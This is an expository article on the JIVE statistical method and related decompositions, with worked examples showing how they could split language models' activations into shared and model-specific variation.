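# Joint and Individual Variation Explained (JIVE) for Comparing the Internal Representations of Language Models

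## Activations of several models as matched tables of data

Joint and Individual Variation Explained (JIVE) is a statistical method for data in which several tables describe the same objects. It splits each table into variation shared by all the tables, structured variation found only in that table, and a remainder. Lock, Hoadley and colleagues introduced it for cancer research in *Joint and Individual Variation Explained (JIVE)* (2013). They used two tables describing the same 234 brain tumour samples. One held the activity of 23,293 genes in each sample, and the other held the levels of 534 microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes.

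JIVE works the same way when the objects are texts and each table holds one language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing those texts. The split should separate what the models share from what is specific to each, at least on those texts. No published study seems to have applied JIVE itself to the activations of several current language models. The evidence on how well the idea works comes from an application to word embeddings (vectors that represent single words) and from closely related decompositions.

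Interpretability researchers mostly study the inner workings of one neural network at a time. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, point out that this leaves open which parts of a finding are specific to one network and which would appear in others. A finding about a shared factor might carry over to a model nobody has examined. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*. They took directions that steer the output of the small model Gemma-2B, translated them with a fitted linear map, and used them to steer the larger Gemma-9B. An individual factor might explain why one model behaves differently from the rest.

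Two hypotheses motivate the search for shared factors. The universality hypothesis holds that networks with similar architectures and training data learn similar internal representations. The bolder Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that the representations of independently trained models converge as the models scale, as summarised in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026). How far they converge is disputed.

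### Layers, the residual stream and activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to each token's vector, drawing on the other tokens as well, and adds it to that vector. If h is a token's vector entering a layer and F(h) is the update, the vector leaving the layer is h + F(h). The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and all the updates from earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text at a given layer, and researchers usually read it from the residual stream.

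Some current models no longer fit this picture exactly. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) widens the residual stream from one vector per token to several parallel ones. Each layer works on a weighted mix of them and writes its output back to all of them with different weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has four such streams, and *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) reports that they point in clearly different directions. Tencent's Hy4 also has four, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. This looks manageable for a table of data, since one can stack the four vectors into one long vector, whereas using only one stream would miss any information in the other three.

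### Why coordinates do not correspond

The activations of two models often cannot be compared coordinate by coordinate, if only because they have different numbers of coordinates. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with about a billion parameters each. Three have activations of 2,048 numbers, and the fourth, Gemma-3, has activations of 1,152. The typical norm of the activation vectors also differs between these models by three orders of magnitude.

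Equal widths would not help much, because the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If we rotate all the vectors in the stream, undo the rotation in each reading matrix and build it into each writing matrix, every coordinate changes but the model's output stays the same. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* on a 200-million-parameter model, after replacing one normalisation step with a version that treats all directions alike. The random rotations changed the model's prediction error by less than it varies between training runs.

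In trained models some coordinates stand out, which should not happen if the axes are wholly arbitrary. In that same 200-million-parameter design, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates out of 1,280 with extreme values. The three researchers tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its adjustments weight by weight and so treats the axes as special. But special coordinates in one model need not have counterparts in another. When Ognev and colleagues matched each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another, the median correlation was only 0.14, and leaving out the outliers did not change it. A linear map, which can mix all the coordinates, explained on average 61 per cent of the variance in one model's activations from those of another. So these models have a good deal in common, but comparing single coordinates reveals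 little of it.

Tokens do not line up across models either, because two models with different vocabularies will split the same sentence in different places. In Raschka's catalogue, the vocabularies of models released in autumn 2026 range from about 115,000 to about 248,000 entries.

### One block per model

The models share the same input texts. For n texts and K models, the activations of each model k form a matrix X_k, called the model's block, with one column per text and one row per activation coordinate. The blocks may have different numbers of rows, because the models' activations may differ in width. They all have n columns, and column 12, for example, must refer to the same text in every block. The coordinates of different models don't need to correspond. *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) sets up its later version of JIVE in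 the same way, with patients instead of texts.

A text of thirty tokens has thirty activations at each layer, but the block has only one column for each text. The simplest solution is pooling, which usually means averaging the vectors of all the tokens. Gabriel and colleagues did this for 200 short inputs and five models, after comparing the average with several ways of picking one token. In three of the models, the first token was useless for this purpose. Its vector also had the largest norm on every input, a known side effect of attention, and the single-token schemes tended to place all the texts along one axis. Averaging avoided this problem, but it was not the best choice for every model. For Mamba, the only one of the five without attention, the last token separated the categories of text better, so using the average for every model may make Mamba look worse than it is.

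The other remedy is to make the "texts" very short. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) step through two models' token sequences for the same passage in parallel and match windows that spell the same characters. If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other has "198" followed by "9", the procedure extends the second window until both spell "1989". It keeps the activation at the last token of each window, which can draw on the rest of the window. Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to four models and obtained four million matched windows from English web text. In 93 per cent of them, every model had a single token. Only nine of about 11,500 passages failed to align to the end, seven of them because of words in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, so alignment might fail more often in a multilingual collection.

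Averaged vectors suit properties of a whole text, such as its language or topic, but blur anything that changes from word to word. Windows keep that detail and supply far more columns, but neighbouring windows come from the same passage, so they are not independent observations.

One must also choose a layer for each model, and no choice is neutral. The five models of Gabriel and colleagues have between 17 and 49 layers, counting the initial token vectors as one. In the middle layers of the four transformers (the attention-based models), two dimensions held 98 per cent or more of the variance, while in the middle of Mamba they held 10 to 20 per cent. Matching layers by number would mean little here, so the researchers compared layers at the same fraction of each model's depth. The models arranged the texts most similarly at the start, where word overlap explains the similarity, and at the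 final layer, and less similarly in between. In the four models of Ognev and colleagues, by contrast, activations translated into one another somewhat better at half depth than at 85 per cent. They describe depth as a free parameter that they fixed once. Fraction of depth is itself becoming ambiguous. GLM-5.4, in Raschka's catalogue, runs its middle layers twice, so its 78 distinct layers make 106 steps.

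### A worked example

Suppose a model with only three coordinates processes four texts: an English question about football, an English statement about cooking, a French question about cooking and a French statement about football. Its block might look like this.

| | English question, football | English statement, cooking | French question, cooking | French statement, football | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
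| Coordinate 1 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Coordinate 2 | 8 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Coordinate 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Centring subtracts each row's mean from that row, leaving only the variation over the texts. The rows become (5, 3, −3, −5), (2, 6, −6, −2) and (4, 0, 0, −4). The first two are independent, and the third now equals the first minus half the second, so the centred block has rank 2.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites a matrix as a sum of pieces, each the product of a strength (the singular value), a column of length one and a row of length one. The columns of different pieces are perpendicular to each other, and so are the rows. For this block there are two pieces:

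- strength 12, column (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), row (1/2, 1/2, −1/2, −1/2)
- strength 6, column (1/3, −2/3, 2/3), row (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2)

For example, adding the pieces gives 12 × 2/3 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 5 for the top left entry. These pieces are the principal components of the block. The squared strengths, 144 and 36, add up to the total variation of 180, so the first component accounts for 80 per cent of it.

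The row in each piece is a score pattern, with one number per text. The first pattern is positive for English and negative for French, and the second separates questions from statements. The column is the loading, the direction in the model's activation space along which the pattern appears. No single coordinate isolates either pattern, but weighting the three coordinates by 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 and adding them gives (6, 6, −6, −6), which depends only on the text's language.

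The score space of the block, also called its row space, is the set of all weighted sums of the two patterns. It contains exactly the score patterns that a weighted sum of the coordinates can reproduce, which are the patterns that can be "read linearly" from the model. Here it is a plane in the four-dimensional space of all ways to assign one number to each text. The pattern that separates football from cooking, (1/2, −1/2, −1/2, 1/2), lies outside this plane, so no weighted sum of the three coordinates recovers the topic.

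A second model has two coordinates, whose centred rows over the same texts are (3, 1, −3, −1) and (1, 3, −1, −3). Their sum is (4, 4, −4, −4), which is the language pattern again, and their difference is (2, −2, −2, 2), which is the topic. The two models therefore share the language pattern and differ in their other pattern. JIVE calls something shared only in the sense that the same pattern over the texts is present in each block. The models in this example have no neuron in common, and the two loadings cannot be compared because one has three entries and the other has two.

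A model's score space also does not depend on the arbitrary choice of axes for its activations. Rotating the activations, or multiplying them all by a thousand, changes the loadings but not the score space. Scale can still affect the estimated split between joint and individual variation, depending on the method. Lock and colleagues divide each centred block by its overall size so that the largest does not dominate. The version of Feng and colleagues does not need this step because it compares only the score spaces.

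Unlike the blocks in the example, real blocks have nearly the highest possible rank because they contain noise. With 200 texts and 2,000 coordinates, a centred block will typically have rank 199, so its score space contains every possible pattern with mean zero. Since this would be true of every model, they would all appear to share everything. Feng and colleagues therefore first keep only the components of each block whose singular values exceed a threshold, and treat the score patterns of those components as the model's signal. A high threshold gives a more accurate estimate of the remaining patterns, but it may remove a shared pattern that is weak in one of the models.

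## What counts as joint and what counts as individual

Lock and colleagues designed JIVE because older methods tend not to separate what two tables share from strong variation that each table has on its own. They showed this with two simulated tables, each with 50 variables measured on the same 100 objects. Half of the variables in each table contained a common pattern, and each table also had its own division of the objects into five groups. Principal component analysis of the stacked tables gave a leading component that was only weakly related to the common pattern, because the group differences also contributed to it. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sums of the two tables' variables that correlate most highly. The two sums it found agreed closely with each other but had almost nothing to do with the common pattern, because CCA easily fits noise when there are so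 many variables and so few objects. JIVE estimates joint and individual variation together, and its joint scores followed the common pattern closely.

The same problem could arise with language models. In the middle layers of the transformers that Gabriel and colleagues compared, two dimensions hold nearly all the variance. Whatever those dimensions represent would dominate a stacked table, whether or not the models share it.

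### The model and its conditions

JIVE writes the block of each model k as

X_k = J_k + I_k + E_k,

where J_k is the joint part, I_k the individual part and E_k the residual. The two structured parts have low rank and are products of loadings and score patterns:

J_k = U_k S and I_k = W_k S_k.

The r rows of S are the joint score patterns, which are the same for every model. The columns of U_k are model k's loadings on these patterns. S_k contains r_k further patterns that are specific to model k, and W_k contains their loadings.

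J_k + I_k must have rank r + r_k in every model, which guarantees that one can read each joint pattern from each model separately from the individual patterns. Suppose a model has a single coordinate that rises equally for French texts and for questions. One can read only the sum of the two patterns from it, so "French" could not be a joint pattern of a set that includes this model.

The other condition, orthogonality, requires every joint score pattern to be perpendicular to every individual one. For centred patterns, this means that they are uncorrelated over the texts. Lock and colleagues show that any data can be split in a way that meets this condition. If a split violates it, the part of I_k that lies in the joint score space can be moved into J_k without changing their sum. Orthogonality is therefore a convention for dividing the data, and it would be a mistake to report the lack of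 correlation between a model's joint and individual parts as a discovery.

Smilde, Måge and colleagues (2016) point out in *Common and Distinct Components in Data Fusion* that the rule makes percentages of variation meaningful, because the variation of the two parts adds up to the variation of their sum. The rule applies only to score patterns, so the loadings of the joint and individual parts may lie at oblique angles to each other in a model's activation space. Deleting the joint directions from the activations would therefore usually damage the individual part too.

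### Why the joint score space is an intersection

Call Z_k = J_k + I_k the signal of model k. Feng and colleagues replaced the rank condition with conditions on score spaces. Their lemma states that for any set of signals there is exactly one set of matrices J_k and I_k with these properties:

1. Z_k = J_k + I_k for every model.
2. All the J_k have the same score space, and it lies inside the score space of every Z_k.
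3. This joint score space is perpendicular to the score space of every I_k.
4. No pattern except zero lies in the score spaces of all the I_k at once.

These properties imply that the joint score space is the intersection of the models' score spaces, the set of all patterns that one can read linearly from every model. By Property 2, the joint space lies inside the intersection. To show that the intersection contains nothing else, let v be any pattern in the score space of every model.

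- Since Z_k = J_k + I_k, one can write v = j_k + i_k for each model, with j_k in the joint score space and i_k in the score space of I_k.
- By property 3, i_k is perpendicular to the joint space. So j_k must be the projection of v onto that space, and this projection is the same for every model. Call it j.
- Then i_k = v − j is also the same for every model, so it lies in the score spaces of all the I_k.
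- By property 4 it is zero. Hence v = j, and v was a joint pattern all along.

The joint space determines both matrices. Projecting each row of Z_k onto the joint space gives J_k, and I_k is the rest of Z_k.

The lemma fixes the spaces and the matrices, but not the individual patterns within a joint space of two or more dimensions. If the space contains a language pattern and a question pattern, it also contains their sum and difference, which describe the space equally well. So even in perfect data, JIVE can show that two models share a plane of patterns, but not that "language" is one of its natural axes.

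### Three models and four texts

The two small models of the earlier worked example illustrate the definition. Over their four texts, in the same order as before, there are three perpendicular patterns:

- u1 = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 separates English from French
- u2 = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 separates questions from statements
- u3 = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 separates football from cooking

Model A, the one with three coordinates, carries u1 and u2. Model B, with two coordinates, carries u1 and u3. A pattern in both score spaces must satisfy a·u1 + b·u2 = c·u1 + d·u3 for some numbers a, b, c and d. Because the three patterns are perpendicular, this forces b = d = 0. Only multiples of u1 remain, so language is joint. The full split is:

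| | Centred block | Joint part | Individual part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, coordinate 1 | (5, 3, −3, −5) | (4, 4, −4, −4) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| A, coordinate 2 | (2, 6, −6, −2) | (4, 4, −4, −4) | (−2, 2, −2, 2) |
| A, coordinate 3 | (4, 0, 0, −4) | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (2, −2, 2, −2) |
| B, coordinate 1 | (3, 1, −3, −1) | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
| B, coordinate 2 | (1, 3, −1, −3) | (2, 2, −2, −2) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |

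The joint part happens to account for 80 per cent of the variation in both models.

If we add a model C that carries u2 and u3, A and B still share language, A and C share the question pattern, and B and C share the topic. But no pattern is present in all three models, so the joint part is zero and JIVE assigns everything in every model to the individual parts, even though every pattern appears in two models.

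In JIVE, an individual pattern is one that at least one model in the set lacks. Adding models can shrink the joint part but never enlarge it, and a single weak model can remove from it a pattern that all the others have. In a comparison of ten models, one model's individual part might consist entirely of patterns that eight others also represent.

### Patterns that only some models share

Score patterns present in some models but not all are partially shared structure. Yi, Wong and Gaynanova (2022), in *Hierarchical nuclear norm penalization for multi-view data*, give an example with three blocks in which JIVE and AJIVE (the angle-based version of Feng and colleagues) both find two individual patterns in the first block. The second block also contains one of these patterns and the third block contains the other, so neither is unique to the first. One could detect partial sharing by running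 JIVE on every pair of blocks and checking whether any pair shares more than the whole set does. Yi and colleagues object that this takes much more computation and that, with noisy data, the results for different pairs may contradict each other.

Several methods model partial sharing directly. SLIDE, which Gaynanova and Li (2017) introduced in *Structural Learning and Integrative Decomposition of Multi-View Data*, uses one list of score patterns for all the blocks and a grid of zeros and ones to record which blocks contain each pattern. For models A, B and C, it would list u1, u2 and u3 and correctly mark each as present in two models. Finding the right grid is difficult, since even three blocks and at most ten patterns allow 19,448 of them. SLIDE therefore narrows them to a short list and chooses from it by how well each grid predicts held-out parts of the data.

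SLIDE also requires all its patterns to be perpendicular to each other, though patterns in real models need not be. Prothero, Jiang and colleagues (2022) relax this requirement in *Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)*. DIVAS gives every subset of blocks its own score space. It starts with the patterns common to all the blocks, then moves to subsets with one block fewer, and so on down to single blocks. For each subset, it takes the common patterns that are perpendicular to everything already found for larger subsets containing it. A pattern common to blocks A and B may therefore correlate with one common to A and C. In the paper's running synthetic example, such patterns lie at 60 degrees to each other. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) applies the method to five blocks, which have 31 non-empty subsets, whereas ten language models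 would have 1,023.

*Bidimensional linked matrix factorization for pan-omics pan-cancer analysis* (Lock, Park and Hoadley, 2020) presents BIDIFAC+, which drops orthogonality altogether. It writes the data as a sum of parts, one for each subset of blocks. Infinitely many such sums fit the same data, because one can, for example, always rewrite a shared part as several individual ones. BIDIFAC+ chooses the sum with the smallest penalty, which is the total of all the parts' singular values, weighted by the size of each part. This choice is unique if the score patterns are linearly independent and the loadings are too. In simulations with three blocks, BIDIFAC+ usually recovered the parts at least as well as SLIDE, even when SLIDE received the correct ranks. It did worse when each part had a single weak pattern, because the penalty shrank these patterns too much. The simulated patterns were independent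 but not exactly orthogonal, which favours BIDIFAC+, though real data are probably more like that too.

BIDIFAC+ can also find patterns that exist only within some groups of objects. Lock, Park and Hoadley applied it to four kinds of molecular data on 29 types of cancer. One pattern, found in the gene activity and DNA methylation (a chemical marking of DNA) of 22 types, mainly separated men from women. The other seven types included ovarian, prostate and testicular cancer, where all patients are of one sex, so the difference cannot appear. With language models, the groups could be prose and program code, and a pattern might be common to four models on code only. JIVE has no category for such a pattern. For more than two models, a method that allows partial sharing seems a better starting point, if only to check what JIVE's individual parts contain.

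### Individual parts can still be correlated

Even with two models, an individual pattern in one can be strongly correlated with an individual pattern in the other. The lemma requires the individual score spaces to have no exact pattern in common, but the angle between them can still be small. The cosine of the angle between two centred patterns is their correlation. Two patterns 10 degrees apart therefore have a correlation of 0.98, and without noise both would still count as individual under the definition.

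Suppose model D carries u1 and the pattern (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2, which separates the two English texts and is zero for both French ones. When D is compared with model A, language is again joint. A's individual pattern is u2, the difference between questions and statements in either language. It lies at 45 degrees to D's individual pattern, so the correlation is 0.71 and each pattern accounts for half the variance of the other. The models arguably share the distinction between questions and statements, which D makes only in English, but JIVE classifies these patterns as individual. Feng and colleagues built the same 45-degree angle into their simulated test data because the original JIVE algorithm misclassifies such correlated patterns as joint.

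Gaynanova and Li show that with two blocks, one can divide each individual part further into a piece perpendicular to the other block's individual part and a piece correlated with it. They also tried moving the correlated piece into the shared part, as SLIDE does, and found that the split is then no longer unique. With SLIDE, one could count u2 as shared and leave D with a remainder of its own, or count D's pattern as shared and leave the remainder to A. The models are associated in both versions, but which of them has something extra is an arbitrary choice. It seems safer to keep JIVE's definition and report the correlations between the individual parts alongside it.

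With three models, a pattern can count as individual even though it can be computed exactly from the other two models together. This happens to the third model's pattern if one model carries only u1, another only u2 and the third only u1 + u2, because no two of them share a pattern. DIVAS does not cover this case either. Prothero and colleagues require the patterns of all the subsets to be linearly independent, and they state that such a decomposition exists for every set of signals. That claim is too strong, because the three patterns here are dependent and no other assignment to subsets fits. This case could matter for language models if a small model merges two distinctions that larger models keep separate.

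### What orthogonality does to a refined concept

The rule that individual patterns must be perpendicular to joint ones affects what the parts mean. Suppose two models both distinguish legal texts from others, and one of them also has a feature for criminal law. Criminal law is a kind of law, so that feature correlates with the shared pattern.

In an example with eight texts, four are unrelated to law, two are about criminal law and two are about civil law. After centring, the shared law pattern is +1/2 on the four legal texts and −1/2 on the others. The criminal-law pattern is +3/4 on the two criminal texts and −1/4 on the other six. Its projection onto the law pattern is +1/4 on the legal texts and −1/4 on the others. JIVE puts this projection into the joint part and the remainder into the individual part. The remainder is +1/2 on the criminal texts, −1/2 on the civil texts and zero on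 the rest.

JIVE therefore splits a single feature in two. One third of its variation becomes joint, and the other two thirds become an individual pattern that contrasts criminal law with civil law. Someone who examined the texts at both ends of this pattern might conclude that the model represents civil law, even if it doesn't. The joint loading also changes, because it now includes half of the direction for criminal law. A researcher who steered the model along this loading to make its output more about law in general would also push it towards criminal law.

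The division between joint and individual variation also depends on the texts. If the collection contained no texts about civil law, the criminal-law pattern would be the same as the law pattern, and the whole feature would become joint.

Smilde and colleagues list three possible conventions: the individual parts can be required to be perpendicular to the joint part, perpendicular to each other, or neither. The first two requirements generally can't both be met. With neither requirement, the criminal-law pattern could stay whole, but any mixture of law and criminal law would qualify equally well as the individual pattern. JIVE gets a unique answer by splitting refinements of shared concepts between the joint and individual parts. This may be acceptable for measuring how much two models share, but it is a poor basis for naming what is specific to one of them.

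### Joint structure from counting dimensions

In the worked example, A and B had to share a pattern whatever they had learned. After centring, the patterns over four texts form a space of only three dimensions, and the score spaces of A and B are both planes through its origin. Two such planes always meet in at least a line, which is the picture Smilde and colleagues use to illustrate a common subspace. Two tables of random numbers with the same ranks would also have had a joint part.

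Two score spaces of dimensions p and q inside a space of dimension m overlap in at least p + q − m dimensions. For n texts and centred blocks, m is n − 1. Suppose two unrelated models each have 2,048 coordinates, the activations have full rank, and there are 3,000 texts. Their score spaces then overlap in at least 2,048 + 2,048 − 2,999 = 1,097 dimensions, more than half of each space. Adding a third unrelated model of the same width lowers this minimum to 146, and adding a fourth lowers it to zero. With 2,049 texts or fewer, all the variation would be joint for any number of such models, as in the earlier case of 200 texts.

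Using more texts removes the forced overlap, but the definition still fails. Smilde and colleagues note that noise tilts the score spaces slightly, so spaces that should intersect no longer do. Ognev and colleagues use four million matched windows, far more than the combined width of their four models (7,296), so nothing forces an overlap. The exact intersection of the raw score spaces is probably zero there, even though linear maps translate between these models fairly well. For full-rank activations, then, the size of the exact intersection normally depends only on the number of texts and the widths of the models, not on what the models have learned.

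The definition is useful only after one cuts each block down to a few strong components. If one keeps 50 components from each of two models over 3,000 texts, their score spaces need not intersect, so patterns that nearly coincide are evidence of shared structure. But what counts as joint then depends on how many components one keeps. In model A, the language pattern is twice as strong as the question pattern. A and C share the question pattern if one keeps both of A's patterns, but nothing if one keeps only the stronger. Feng and colleagues built a similar case into their simulated data, where almost 80 per cent of the joint pattern in one block appears in that block's third component, so keeping only two components there loses the joint part.

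Biologists justify the cut on the grounds that instruments make errors. Feng and colleagues assume that every singular value of the noise is smaller than the smallest singular value of the signal, so a threshold between them separates the two. Activations have no such measurement error, because the same model given the same text computes the same numbers again, apart from small rounding differences. The residual E_k therefore consists largely of weak variation that the model did compute. A feature active on only a handful of the texts may have little variance and still affect the model's output on those texts. A cut by singular value can put this feature into E_k, where it counts as neither joint nor individual.

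## How the joint and individual parts are estimated

Shared patterns rarely match exactly in real activations, so an estimation method must handle patterns that nearly match. The original algorithm of Lock and colleagues takes the numbers of joint and individual patterns as given and searches for the split that leaves the smallest residual, without comparing patterns directly.

### Alternating between the two parts

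With r joint patterns and r_k individual patterns for model k, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Centre each block.
2. Divide each block by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Every block then has a total variation of 1.
3. Subtract the current individual parts from the blocks (at the start there are none), stack the results into one tall matrix and keep the r strongest pieces of its SVD. The rows belonging to model k form J_k.
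4. Subtract J_k from each block and keep the r_k strongest pieces of the SVD of the rest. They form I_k.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the residual stops shrinking.

Keeping only the first r components of an SVD gives the closest matrix of rank r, so neither step can increase the residual. The algorithm settles at a split where changing only the joint part or only the individual parts can't reduce the residual further, although changing both at once might.

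Suppose that, after scaling, language accounts for 0.2 of the variation in one model and the question pattern for 0.8. In a second model, language accounts for 0.3 and topic for 0.7. If we ask for one joint pattern and one individual pattern per model, the right split makes language joint and leaves no residual. But the stacked matrix contains 0.5 of language, 0.8 of the question pattern and 0.7 of topic, so step 3 picks the question pattern as joint. Step 4 then assigns language to the first model's individual part and topic to the second's, which leaves the second model's 0.3 of language in the residual. In the next round, the stack contains 0.8 of the question pattern and 0.3 of language, so step 3 makes the same choice and the algorithm stops with a "joint" pattern that the second model lacks. A little noise would normally move the algorithm away from this solution and towards the right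 one, but the residual would shrink very slowly at first, so a loose stopping rule could end the run too early.

Zhou, Cichocki and colleagues (2012) argued in *Group Component Analysis for Multi-block Data* that JIVE may miss a weak pattern that every block contains, because its components depend more on variance than on correlation.

Lock and colleagues choose the ranks by permutation. Shuffling the columns of each block separately destroys the correspondence between blocks but keeps each block's own structure. They keep a joint component only if it is stronger than nearly all those found in the shuffled data. For the individual ranks, they shuffle each row separately, which also destroys the structure within the block.

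### The brain tumour data

Lock and colleagues first applied JIVE to the brain tumour samples, with gene activity in one block and microRNA levels in the other. The test, with 1,000 permutations and a 1 per cent significance level, gave 5 joint patterns, 33 individual patterns for gene activity and 13 for microRNA. The joint patterns accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in gene activity and 23 per cent of the variation in microRNA. The individual patterns accounted for another 58 per cent of the variation in gene activity.

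Other researchers had already sorted these tumours into four subtypes. To see where the subtypes appear, Lock and colleagues computed the share of variation that lies within subtypes rather than between them. A lower share means the subtypes differ more clearly.

| Data | Share of variation within subtypes |
|---|---|
| Gene activity, whole block | 0.84 |
| MicroRNA, whole block | 0.88 |
| Joint part | 0.77 |
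| Gene activity, individual part | 0.90 |
| MicroRNA, individual part | 0.93 |

The differences between subtypes seem to be concentrated in the joint part, even though it is a small part of the gene data. The joint part has a lower share of variation within subtypes than the whole blocks do. Its lack of residual noise, which varies within subtypes, doesn't seem to be the only reason, because the individual parts also lack that noise and have higher shares than the whole blocks. The subtypes were originally defined from gene activity, so the new finding was that microRNA varies along with them.

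### Correlated individual parts

Feng and colleagues criticized this algorithm mainly because it is slow and its output may not satisfy JIVE's own definitions, especially when the individual parts are correlated. Their simulated test has one block with 100 features and another with 10,000, both measured on the same 100 objects. The blocks share one pattern. The small block also has one individual pattern, and the large block has two. The smallest angle between the individual score spaces is 45 degrees.

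With ranks from the permutation test, JIVE reported two joint patterns, but one was the small block's individual pattern, and JIVE estimated that block's individual part as zero. With another standard criterion for choosing ranks, JIVE found no joint part. When Feng and colleagues entered the true ranks by hand, the same algorithm gave the correct split. An earlier version of their work, *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained* (Feng, Hannig and Marron, 2015), had attributed the errors to the alternating steps or the block scaling, but the test with the true ranks suggests that the choice of ranks caused them.

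Shuffling tests whether the blocks are related, but JIVE's definition requires them to contain the same pattern. Two patterns at 45 degrees are correlated far more strongly than anything in shuffled data, and the test cannot distinguish them from two noisy copies of one pattern.

### The three steps of AJIVE

AJIVE compares the score patterns directly and needs no alternation.

1. **Truncate.** Take the SVD of each centred block and keep the components whose singular values exceed a threshold. The r_k score patterns that remain are perpendicular and have length one. Call the matrix with these patterns as rows V_k.
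2. **Decompose the stacked score patterns.** Stack V_1 to V_K into one matrix M and take its SVD. A large singular value marks a pattern that lies in or near every model's score space. Keep the patterns whose squared singular values exceed the two limits described below.
3. **Project.** Drop any of these patterns that is weaker in some block than that block's threshold from step 1. Project every block onto the remaining ones to get J_k. Take the SVD of the rest of each block and apply the threshold from step 1 again. The components above it form I_k, and those below it form E_k.

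One limit in step 2 is meant to exclude patterns that appear joint only by chance. AJIVE replaces each score space with a random one of the same dimension, records the largest squared singular value, and repeats this many times. A pattern counts as joint only if its own squared singular value exceeds 95 per cent of the recorded values.

The other limit allows for noise, which tilts each estimated score space away from the true one. Wedin's theorem bounds the sine of the tilt by the strength of the noise along the signal's directions, divided by the smallest singular value kept. AJIVE estimates this strength by projecting the block 1,000 times onto random directions outside its signal. If model k's score space tilts by at most θ_k, the squared singular value of a joint pattern must be at least K − (sin²θ_1 + … + sin²θ_K). This limit works only if step 1 keeps about the right number of components.

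### Two models by hand

Take one pattern of length one from each of two models, with an angle φ between them. M then has two rows, and multiplying M by its transpose gives

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | cos φ |
| Model 2 | cos φ | 1 |

The eigenvalues of this small matrix are the squared singular values of M. They are 1 + cos φ, for the sum of the two patterns, and 1 − cos φ, for their difference.

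| Angle | Correlation | Squared singular values |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 2 and 0 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 1.98 and 0.02 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 1.71 and 0.29 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 and 1 |

When each model has several patterns, one can always rotate the patterns within each score space so that each is perpendicular to all but one of the other model's patterns. The angles between the matched pairs are the principal angles, and each pair behaves like the two-row case. Models A and B from the earlier examples share the language pattern and their other patterns are perpendicular, so their squared singular values are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Models A and D also share the language pattern, but their other patterns are 45 degrees apart, which gives 2, 1.71, 0.29 and 0.

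Whether AJIVE counts 1.71 as joint depends on the noise. If noise tilts each score space by at most 20 degrees, the limit is 2 − 2 sin² 20° = 1.77. Since 1.71 is below this, only language is joint. The limit corresponds to an angle of 40 degrees, the farthest apart two copies of one pattern can end up if they tilt in opposite directions. If the tilt can reach 25 degrees, the limit falls to 1.64 and the second pair becomes joint as well. AJIVE would then report the pair's average, scaled to length one. For A and D this is about (0.65, −0.65, 0.27, −0.27), halfway between "question" and "question, but only in English" and 22.5 degrees from each.

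With K models, the squared singular values can reach K, and intermediate values are ambiguous. For three models, a value of 2 can mean that two of them share a pattern exactly and the third lacks it, or that all three have versions of a pattern with pairwise correlations of 0.5.

For ten models with tilts of up to 20 degrees, the limit is 8.83. A pattern that nine models contain and the tenth lacks reaches 9 and passes, so the check in step 3 has to remove it. This happened when Feng and colleagues applied AJIVE to four kinds of data on 616 breast tumours. Step 2 identified two possible joint patterns, but step 3 dropped one because it was too weak in the mutation data. They then ran steps 2 and 3 again on the individual parts of the other three blocks and recovered a pattern common to those three, which separated one subtype from the rest almost perfectly. With language models, a second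 run of this kind would take little computation and could be used to look for patterns that all but one model share.

### The same subspace by a slower route

COBE (common orthogonal basis extraction), the method of Zhou and colleagues, also begins by reducing each block separately. It then searches for the pattern closest to all the score spaces, then for the next closest one perpendicular to it, and so on. Feng and colleagues show that this problem has the same solution as the SVD of M. On their simulated data, COBE gave the correct split but took 422 seconds, compared with 10.8 seconds for AJIVE and 121 for the original JIVE. On the breast tumour data, COBE found no joint part with its default cutoff and failed to finish with a much looser one.

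### CJIVE and new texts

*Interpretive JIVE* (Murden, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for two blocks, AJIVE amounts to canonical correlation analysis (CCA) of the principal component scores. The joint score pattern is the scaled average of the two canonical variables (the most highly correlated weighted sums of each block's scores), and their correlation is one less than the square of the corresponding singular value of M. Reducing each block to a few components first largely keeps CCA from fitting noise.

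CJIVE replaces AJIVE's limits with a permutation test. It repeatedly shuffles the objects in one block, records the largest canonical correlation each time, and counts a component as joint if its correlation exceeds nearly all of the recorded ones. "Joint" in CJIVE therefore means correlated beyond chance, which is a drawback for comparing language models. With thousands of texts, even a correlation of 0.1 is statistically significant, so CJIVE would treat two loosely related patterns as one joint pattern.

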